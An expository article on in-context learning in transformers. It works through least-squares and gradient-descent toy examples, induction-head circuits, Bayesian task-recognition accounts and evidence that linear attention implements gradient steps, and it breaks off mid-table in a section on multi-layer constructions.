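# In-context learning as an algorithm inside the model, and why inputs and outputs do not reveal it

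## What is in-context learning, and what would count as an algorithm for it?

In-context learning happens when a model uses information in the prompt to improve at a task, while its weights stay the same. For example, a language model given the lines "cat: chat" and "dog: chien", followed by "house:", will very likely continue with "maison". The model processes the examples as ordinary input, with the same weights it uses for any other text.

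One explanation is that training has built a learning procedure into those parameters, and the model runs this procedure on each prompt. The procedure would be an in-context algorithm, meaning the steps by which a fixed model turns the examples in a prompt into a prediction.

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, which do not always capture the same thing. The first is how accuracy changes as the number of examples in the prompt rises. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this measure. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example, and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in the prompt (typically 10 to 100). The second is how the model's loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token, changes over a long text.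 *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) took the loss at the 500th token of a text, subtracted the loss at the 50th, and averaged the difference over many texts. A more negative result means the model gains more from context.

A definition of in-context learning based on falling loss covers a wide range of behaviours. Late chapters of a novel are easier to predict partly because the characters' names have already appeared, which few people would call learning a task. Olsson and colleagues concede that their measure does not isolate specific behaviours. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, welcome this breadth. They argue that any kind of sequence in which context non-trivially lowers later loss elicits some in-context learning, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, following an instruction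 or continuing a time series. They also observe that most theoretical and mechanistic work has focused on the narrow case of input-output examples. There is good reason for this focus, because in that case a researcher can write down what a competent learner should answer.

The idea is older than large language models. Brown and colleagues compare their set-up to RL², a 2016 method for training recurrent networks across many reinforcement-learning problems, and to a 2001 paper by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell. In both, an outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, while an inner loop adapts to the task at hand through the network's activations alone. GPT-2 had already shown some of this ability. Apart from its 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was striking because its outer loop was ordinary next-word prediction, with no one setting it tasks to learn from examples. According to *From Frege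 to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, the inner procedure can have a different learning rate, update rule or set of built-in preferences from the outer one.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final value of the residual stream at the last position. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

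Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the residual-stream vector at every position by learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reads these as a request, an address and the stored content. At position $i$ the head outputs

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

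where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The sum runs only over $j\le i$, so a position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The layer's other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small ordinary neural network that works on each position separately.

The learned matrices are weights and stay the same for every prompt. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ and the vectors in the residual stream are activations, which change with every prompt. The weights determine how positions are matched, but which positions match also depends on the prompt. A fixed network can therefore treat different examples differently, as induction heads do when they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it.

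### A task small enough to check by hand

English-to-French prompts are poorly suited to testing which algorithm a model runs, because no formula gives the right translation. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) instead uses prompts built from linear functions. For each prompt, the experimenters draw a hidden vector $w$ of 20 numbers and some random inputs $x_i$, compute $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, and give the model the pairs followed by a new input. Each prompt has a different $w$, so the examples in the prompt are the only evidence about its function.

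A simpler version of the same task uses one number in place of twenty. For example, the prompt could be the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with 3 as the query.

Least squares picks the linear function with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the inputs and the vector $y$ holds the outputs, then, given enough independent examples,

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

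In one dimension this is the sum of the products $x_iy_i$ divided by the sum of the squares $x_i^2$. Here it gives $\hat w = (1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4)/(1^2+2^2) = 10/5 = 2$, so the answer to the query is $3\times 2 = 6$.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$:

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the slope shrinks to $10/6$ and the answer to 5. On noise-free data like this, the penalty only makes the answer less accurate, but it improves predictions when the outputs contain noise.

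Gradient descent reaches a slope by repeated small changes in the direction that reduces error fastest. For $n$ examples, step size $\eta$ and half the mean squared error as the loss, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(Xw_t-y).$$

Starting from $w_0=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the first step gives a slope of 0.5 and an answer of 1.5. The second gives 0.875, and further steps creep up towards 2. With $\eta=0.4$, however, the very first step lands on 2 exactly. (Whether small transformers compute such steps with their attention layers is a question for a later section.)

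### Function, algorithm and circuit

The coincidence at $\eta=0.4$ shows that different algorithms can produce the same prediction. A model that answers 6 may have divided 10 by 5, taken one gradient step of the right size, or done something else. It helps to distinguish three descriptions of a model. Its input-output function maps every prompt to a prediction. Its algorithm is the sequence of steps and intermediate quantities that produces those predictions. Its circuit is the set of attention heads, MLPs and directions in the residual stream that carries out those steps.

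Several algorithms can compute the same function, and a model could implement each of them in different ways. For example, a model can compute least squares by inverting $X^\top X$ directly, updating a running inverse one example at a time, or taking gradient steps until the fitted weights stop changing. Some of these algorithms need a running sum of $x_iy_i$, which could be in the output of a single attention head or spread across a dozen.

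Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, place their work in a similar scheme, the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the study of vision. They aim for an explanation at Marr's "computational" level, by identifying the kind of algorithm a transformer runs. This is loose usage, because Marr put algorithms one level down. The difference matters a little because one of their main measures, the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs, captures agreement regardless of the algorithm behind it, as they acknowledge. "The transformer does least squares" can be a claim about any of the three descriptions, and a claim about the circuit needs much more evidence than a claim about the function.

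### A working test for a learning algorithm

A change in output when the prompt changes is little evidence of in-context learning because, as Zhao remarks, every conditional model does that. A learning algorithm also doesn't have to involve a neural network. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that ordinary least squares is an in-context learner, in the sense that it takes a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs. Trained models are special because optimization over a distribution of prompts can produce such a procedure without anyone writing it down.

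A usable test is whether the model has an internal state that depends on the examples, a rule for updating that state, and a way of applying it to new queries. Akyürek and colleagues hypothesize an algorithm of this kind, in which the activations encode a smaller model and the transformer updates it as new examples appear.

In the running example, the state could be a pair of sums, one for $x_iy_i$ and one for $x_i^2$. After (1, 2) the sums are 2 and 1, and after (2, 4) they are 10 and 5. The query 3 then yields $3\times 10/5=6$, and the query 7 would yield 14 from the same state. By contrast, a network that stores a vector and later repeats it has a state but no new query to apply it to. Lampinen and colleagues count that as minimal in-context learning because such a network can handle vectors that were not in its training data, but it would fail the stricter test.

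In a transformer, the updates can follow the order of the examples or run from layer to layer, with each layer processing all the examples again. In the second case, the number of layers limits the number of steps.

### Learning a task or recognizing it

The model may instead answer 6 because its weights already contain the task "double the number" and the two examples only select it.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, for instance "short biography", which governs how the text runs on. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" calls on the same ability: the lines point to a shared concept,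 and the concept makes "Polish" likely. For a context $C$, a query $x$ and possible tasks or concepts $\tau$, the ideal prediction is the Bayesian posterior predictive,

$$p(y\mid C,x)=\int p(y\mid x,\tau)\,p(\tau\mid C)\,d\tau ,$$

an average of what each task would predict, weighted by how probable the task is in light of the context. More examples sharpen the weights. Relative to the true concept, a rival's weight shrinks like $\exp(n\,r)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If each example is typically half as likely under the rival, ten examples cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand.

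The proof needs strong assumptions: documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (chains of unseen states that emit tokens), the trained model matches the training distribution exactly, and the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family seen in training. Prompts also join examples in ways that ordinary text does not. A biography would follow "German" with an occupation, not with "Mahatma Gandhi", so the evidence for the concept in each example has to outweigh the disturbance from these unnatural joins. On a small synthetic dataset generated from a mixture of hidden Markov models, both transformers and LSTMs (an older recurrent architecture) learned in context, which suggests that the effect does not depend on attention. Larger models also did better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The theory doesn't explain this, because it describes the training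 distribution and not the network.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) applies similar reasoning to networks trained on sequences from several biased coins, and finds a case where context makes predictions worse. For example, an ideal predictor for two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, might be given a fair coin instead. Before any toss, it predicts heads with 50% probability, for an expected loss of 1 bit. After one head, it favours the heads-biased coin and predicts heads with 82% probability, which raises its expected loss on the next fair toss to about 1.38 bits.

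Researchers disagree about whether real language models behave like ideal Bayesians. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions do not drift in a direction the Bayesian could foresee.

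Picking out a stored task counts as learning by the test above, because the posterior over tasks is a state that depends on the examples, Bayes' rule updates it, and the posterior predictive applies it to new queries. If the weights hold only "double" and "triple", most people would still call this recognition, and a prompt with a hidden slope of 2.37 would expose the limitation. But if the store holds every possible slope, with a bell-curve prior of variance $s^2$ around zero, and the outputs have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then the mean of the posterior predictive is exactly the ridge regression answer, with $\lambda=\sigma^2/s^2$. When the two variances are equal, $\lambda$ is 1 and the ideal recognizer answers 5, as ridge regression did.

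So the border between learning a task and retrieving it depends on how many tasks the weights already cover. Brown and colleagues treated it as a spectrum. They guessed that GPT-3 learns to unscramble words from scratch but must have learned translation in training. Researchers still disagree, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, sort much of the literature into an "algorithmic camp", which holds that the model executes a learning procedure, and a "representation camp", which holds that it retrieves what pretraining stored. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because a problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one, as *From Frege to chatGPT* observes, and each camp can cite the loop that supports its view. The rest concerns tasks outside the training family, where a general procedure should still work but retrieval from a finite store should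 fail.

### Tools for looking inside

Claims about algorithms and circuits call for evidence from the activations, and researchers have three standard ways of getting it.

A linear probe is a linear map fitted to read a quantity from a model's activations. To look for the slope in the running example, an experimenter would run the model on many prompts with known slopes, record the residual stream at some layer, fit the map on part of the data and test it on the rest. Akyürek and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the late layers of their models encode weight vectors and the moment matrices that regression uses, but non-linearly, so a purely linear probe would not have been enough. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A flexible probe can also sometimes compute the quantity from the examples, which are present in the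 activations too.

Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and measures how much worse the model performs. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Ablation tests whether the model uses a component, which a probe cannot do, but the results can mislead. The missing part may have supplied something that every task needs, or another head may take over its work and hide its importance.

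Activation patching replaces part of one run's activations with those from another run to test whether that part drives the output. For example, a model could be given the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) with query 3, where the answer is 6, and then a second prompt (1, 3), (2, 6) with the same query, where the answer is 9. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from 6 to 9, that output contains information derived from the second prompt's examples. The information could be the slope, 3, or the finished answer, 9. Changing the first prompt's query to 4 distinguishes the two, because copying the slope would give 12, while copying the answer would still give 9.

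## How do induction heads learn from the prompt?

An induction head raises the probability of whatever token followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after analyzing small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Researchers have traced the whole algorithm in such models, from the weights to the prediction, so induction heads are a good first case.

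### The circuit on a four-token prompt

Suppose the prompt is "A B C A" and the model should answer B. Attention works by matching, and the final A matches the first A. But copying from that position would give A again, and B itself doesn't match A.

The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied get around this only crudely, by raising the probability of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt and often follow the current token in ordinary text. This method doesn't help with pairs of tokens that rarely or never occurred together in training.

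A two-layer model can do better by combining two attention heads. In layer 1, a previous-token head adds a record to each position of the token before it. In layer 2, an induction head compares the current token with these records and copies the token at the position whose record matches. Besides its query, key and value maps, each head has an output map, which the earlier formula for attention leaves out. This map converts the head's result into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

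| Map | Previous-token head, at position 2 (B) | Induction head, at position 4 (the final A) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Encodes the current position, so as to match the one before it | Encodes the current token, A |
| Key | Encodes each position | Encodes each position's predecessor, which at position 2 is A |
| Value | Carries the token at position 1, A | Carries the token at position 2, B |
| Output | Adds "preceded by A" to the residual stream | Raises the score of B as the next token |

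As a numerical example of the layer-2 match, suppose A, B and C are the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the query map multiplies by 10. The final A then has the query (10, 0, 0). The four keys are (0, 0, 0) for the first position, which has no predecessor, then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Without the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are 0, 10, 0 and 0, so the second position gets $e^{10}/(e^{10}+3)$ of the attention, or more than 99.9%.

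A standard transformer needs two layers to form an induction head because a key in layer 1 can depend only on its own token and that token's position. No head has yet brought in information about the token before it.

A model can build an induction head in at least one other way. Olsson and colleagues report signs of it in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds previous occurrences of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends there. Both circuits predict B after "A B C A", so here two different algorithms implement the same input-output function.

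### From copying to counting

In a longer prompt, earlier occurrences of the current token often have different successors. For example, in "A B A C A B A B A", B has followed A three times and C once. The four tokens that follow an A match the query equally well, so each receives a quarter of the attention. The head's output is the average of their value vectors, so it predicts B with probability 3/4 and C with 1/4.

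Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, named this kind of head and proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can compute such frequencies. (A real transformer exponentiates its final scores, so it can only approximate the right probabilities in this way, but the approximation can be very close.)

Raw frequencies are not the best answer after so few observations. If every set of successor probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the ideal Bayesian estimate of the chance that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

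$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ counts all the successors of $i$ so far, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. With three possible tokens, this gives 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A, which has never followed itself but might. The extra counts work like the penalty in ridge regression, in that they matter less as evidence accumulates. After 300 Bs and 100 Cs, the estimate for B is 301/403, or about 0.747.

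This procedure already meets the test for a learning algorithm. Its state is the set of residual-stream vectors that pair each token with its predecessor, and each new token updates the state by adding a pair. The model can then apply the state to the next token. If the prompt above continued with B, the model would use the same stored pairs to predict A, which has followed every earlier B.

The state is a list of examples rather than a summary. Olsson and colleagues compare the procedure to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which answers a new query by finding the most similar stored example. Because the procedure is in the weights but the facts about which token follows which come from the prompt, the head can work on pairs that never occurred in training. A stored table of word frequencies could not do this.

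### How strong is the evidence?

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help on such a sequence, yet the induction heads attended to the tokens the researchers had predicted. The weights of the two-layer model they analyzed also supported the account. One layer-1 head attended mainly to the previous token, and several layer-2 heads used its output to compute their keys. The matrices for matching and copying in those layer-2 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of a map that turns a token's vector into a higher score for the same token.

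Tracing weights in this way becomes very hard once a model has MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. Researchers can apply this test to any transformer, but it only identifies what a head does, and the circuit behind it may still be unknown.

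"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. The gain from context, measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable.) The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models, and induction heads formed in the same window.

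The predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

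$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. A single layer can now form an induction head, and one-layer models duly showed the jump that they had lacked. In two-layer models it came earlier.

The ablations are even stronger evidence, but only for small models. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In those with MLPs, removing the heads also greatly reduced in-context learning, but this only suggests that they play a primary role, since some of the learning may come from heads and MLPs working together.

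"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models. For those models, the case that induction heads drive in-context learning rests largely on the two appearing at about the same time in training, with about 15 snapshots per model, and on the resemblance to smaller models. Perhaps a general ability to combine heads across layers develops in that window and produces induction heads along with other mechanisms. The paper's measure of in-context learning is also about the same for a tiny two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure leaves out.

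Others have since run ablations in language models with MLPs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, removing every induction head reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect on any of the models. This is good causal evidence that induction heads matter beyond toy models, though the task was well suited to them.

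Induction heads are part of the explanation, but they don't work alone in a full transformer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small open models, removing the strongest induction head impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

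Edelman and colleagues studied the jump on a task where the right answer is known. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chains had two or three possible tokens, and each sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the prompt.

The models learned in distinct stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. Then they predicted from how often each token had appeared overall. After a plateau, they switched quite quickly to counting which tokens had followed the current one. In the nine-token prompt above, predictions from overall frequency would make A the most likely next token, with a probability of about 5/9, even though A has never followed A. One-layer models never made the final switch.

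The attention patterns at the end of training also fit the two-layer circuit. Layer 1 attended to the previous token, and layer 2 attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token.

The middle stage seems to hinder learning. When the researchers trained models on chains where overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned to count successors much faster, even when tested on the original chains. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the experiments are limited by their assumption of unlimited training data. The models had no small set of chains to memorize, so we can't tell from the results when a model would memorize instead.

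Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked which parts must be in place before the jump. Each prompt contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query picture of one of those characters, which the model had to label. The labels were random in every prompt, so the model couldn't learn them in advance. The two-layer, attention-only transformers first learned only to choose between the two labels in the prompt, and their accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time. It then rose abruptly to 99.99%. The models also did well on characters they had never seen.

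To find the cause, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the activations at their ideal values from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. They call this clamping. It separated three components:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward, in layer 1;
- matching the query to the right key, in layer 2;
- copying the attended label to the output.

Earlier work had focused on the first two components, but copying also mattered. Each component improved fairly smoothly when the other two were already in place. The plateau and jump appeared when the model had to learn several components together.

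A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose a model must learn three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product should be 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is only about 0.01, because improving one component hardly helps while the others are poor. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, it is 0.9, and $a$ starts growing immediately. A model's ability can therefore improve abruptly even if its components change gradually.

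The components also help explain when the jump comes. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn but didn't slow copying, while more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay it too.

Singh and colleagues also found a clear case of heads compensating for one another in an ablation. The model scored about 98% with its strongest induction head as the only head left in layer 2, yet removing just that head lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point, to 98%. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the head was unimportant.

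### Copying words and copying meanings

Language models often have to reproduce something other than the exact tokens in the prompt. A translated word, for example, may have more or fewer tokens than the original, so copying one token at a time would not work. Olsson and colleagues had already found a head in their largest family of models that passed the random-token test and also attended to the matching word in a sentence's earlier translation.

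Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models copy single tokens and whole words by separate routes. They used activation patching to find heads that carry a whole word at once in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. One tokenizer, for instance, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word, a head that copies only the next token will promote "w". If a head's output at that point also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head is probably carrying the whole word. The heads they found this way tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually store its meaning. They call these concept induction heads, as opposed to token induction heads, which copy only the next token.

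Removing the token induction heads from Llama-2-7b left it unable to copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate. Removing the concept induction heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. It could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since both kinds of head can handle them. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Results were similar across the Llama models and OLMo-2, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

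Patching gives more direct evidence of what the concept heads carry. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for another word, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". So the heads seem to carry a meaning largely independent of language, and something else seems to determine the output language. This extends induction well beyond literal repetition, although the relevant meaning must still be somewhere in the prompt.

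### What copying and counting leave out

In-context learning from labelled pairs can be simpler than it looks. Singh and colleagues' models learned new labels from a single example, but the query always showed the same character as one of the examples, so the models only had to find that character and copy the label after it.

Looser matching can also extend to categories. One head in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2". The label depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second a fruit or an animal. At the colon of a new line, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. This works because the model can already represent June as a month and a grape as a fruit, so the head only has to find a similar line and copy its label.

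Evidence also suggests that other heads matter more for learning a task from examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with heads that carry function vectors, which encode the task to perform. In all three models, removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples more than removing the induction heads did. In token prediction, the harm from removing induction heads grew with position in the text and eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples and the fall in loss at later tokens thus depend on partly different components, and Olsson and colleagues' main results concern the fall in loss.

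The linear task from the previous section shows the limit most clearly. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4) with 3 as the query, an exact-match induction head has nothing to copy, because 3 has not appeared before. A head that matches more loosely could attend to both examples and average their outputs, but attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average must lie between 2 and 4. The right answer is 6, so a model has to calculate with the examples as well as retrieve them.

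## Do small transformers run gradient descent inside one forward pass?

Transformers can learn to calculate with the examples in a prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* trained a 12-layer, 9.5-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on linear functions of 20 inputs. The model's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares has no error from the 20th example on, because 20 noise-free examples determine the 20 weights.

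Memorizing weight vectors from training doesn't explain this result. The model saw 32 million of them, and answering each prompt with the best one would have given an error of about 0.2. Another model, trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, did about as well, even though the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

The model also behaved like least squares on prompts with fewer than 20 examples, which many linear functions fit perfectly. In that case, least squares conventionally picks the function with the smallest weights. To find the weights the model was in effect using, the researchers measured how its prediction changed as they varied the query. These weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the least-squares weights.

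The model computes something close to least squares on prompts like those it was trained on. Many procedures can produce a least-squares solution, and the best-known proposal is that the model uses gradient descent.

### One attention layer can take one gradient step

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from a simple construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which makes two simplifications. First, each example's input and output share one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query is the token $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. Second, it uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the weight on each example is the raw match between its key and the query. These weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so the head's answer on the running example is no longer limited to between 2 and 4, as it was with softmax.

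Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, write out essentially the same weights in a slightly simpler form. The query and key matrices keep the input $x$ and discard the output $y$. The value matrix does the reverse, and multiplies $y$ by a constant $\eta$. The layer's answer is then

$$\hat y = \eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

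For the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) with 3 as the query, the calculation is:

| Example | Match with the query | Output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Sum | | | 30 |

The layer answers $30\eta$, which is 6 when $\eta=0.2$.

Gradient descent gives the same formula. At $w=0$, the update rule from the first section keeps only the products of inputs and outputs. If the loss adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them, one step of size $\eta$ leads to

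$$w_1=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,$$

and applying $w_1$ to the query gives exactly the layer's answer. (This is the same step that landed on the right slope with $\eta=0.4$ earlier. That loss was an average over two examples, so its step size was twice as large.)

The right answer at $\eta=0.2$ is a coincidence, though. On the prompt (1, 2), (3, 6), the same layer would reach a slope of $0.2\times(2+18)=4$ and output 12. Least squares gets the right slope on both prompts because it divides by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 5 for the first and 10 for the second. A single linear-attention layer can't adjust its step size to the prompt this way because the step size is fixed in its weights, so training can only find the value that works best on average.

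### Does training find these weights?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples of a linear function of ten inputs, drawing a new function for each prompt. They then built a second layer by hand from their construction and tuned only its step size.

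On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers made nearly identical predictions. Their predictions also changed in nearly the same way when the query changed. For predictors that are linear in the query, this means both layers applied nearly the same weight vector.

Different algorithms can still agree on all of this, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. A direct comparison would mislead, because doubling one matrix product in the layer and halving another leaves the layer's function unchanged. After they corrected for this, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. They also averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the originals, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a much higher loss.

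In another test, they repeatedly applied the trained layer, which they had trained to make only one update. The loss quickly diverged, as it did for gradient descent with a step size tuned for a single step. When they shrank the layer's updates and those of gradient descent by a quarter, both losses fell steadily for 50 steps. So the layer seems to have learned an update rule that works from more than one starting point.

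This is strong evidence about the circuit as well as the function. The match with gradient descent depends on varied training data. When the researchers reused a very small fixed set of tasks, as few as 128, the trained layer failed to match gradient descent. With more than 2,048 tasks, the match was almost perfect.

### Why one layer settles on gradient descent

Mahankali and colleagues explained the match by proving that one linear-attention layer minimizes its training loss by taking a single gradient step with the right step size. Their proof assumes that inputs and hidden weights are drawn from standard normal distributions and that the outputs contain some noise. The ideal predictor is then ridge regression, and the layer's training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between its effective weight vector and the ridge solution. The layer can't compute that solution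 exactly, because it would need the inverse of a matrix that depends on the examples, and the gradient step is the closest it can get.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves a very similar result for noise-free outputs. For $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, its formula gives a best step size of $\eta=1/(n+d+1)$ when the inputs are independent and have equal variance. With two examples of one input each, $\eta$ is 1/4, so the layer that does best on average would answer 7.5 on the running example, which is a poor answer for this prompt.

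The same formula gives the expected error of the best single gradient step as $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, on a scale where answering zero scores 1. With $d = 20$ inputs, this error is 0.51 after $n = 20$ examples and 0.34 after 40. The 12-layer transformer's errors are 0.02 and 0.0006, so it does much more than take one gradient step.

Real inputs often vary more in some directions than in others. A single step size suits such data poorly, because a step that is safe in the widest direction is too small in the narrow ones. A preconditioner fixes this by rescaling the step in each direction. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best linear-attention layer includes one. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, it multiplies the average gradient by

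$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose two inputs have variances 9 and 1. With unlimited examples, the multipliers would be 1/9 and 1, which exactly undo the difference in spread. With 20 examples they are about 0.10 and 0.65, and with two they fall to 0.05 and 0.15. The second term in the denominator shrinks the multipliers more when examples are scarce, much like the penalty in ridge regression.

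These theorems describe the lowest point of the training loss, but the loss is not convex, so training could get stuck before reaching it. According to Mahankali and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that, for one layer, gradient flow (an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps) converges to the global minimum.

The theory also suggests that the architecture mostly explains why the layer learns gradient descent. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear functions in the training prompts with non-linear ones, such as the outputs of randomly weighted neural networks. Under mild symmetry conditions, the best layer still took one gradient step towards a linear fit. A layer that can only add up products of inputs and outputs can implement few other algorithms, so finding gradient descent there is less surprising than it sounds.

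### More layers and the variant GD++

A transformer with several layers could take several gradient steps without storing the fitted weights. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer subtracts from every example's output the part that the latest step has explained, and the next layer fits what is left. The query's own entry accumulates the answer with its sign reversed, and the model flips the sign at the end. With $\eta=0.1$, the running example goes as follows.

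| After layer | First example | Second example | Answer for query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 3 |
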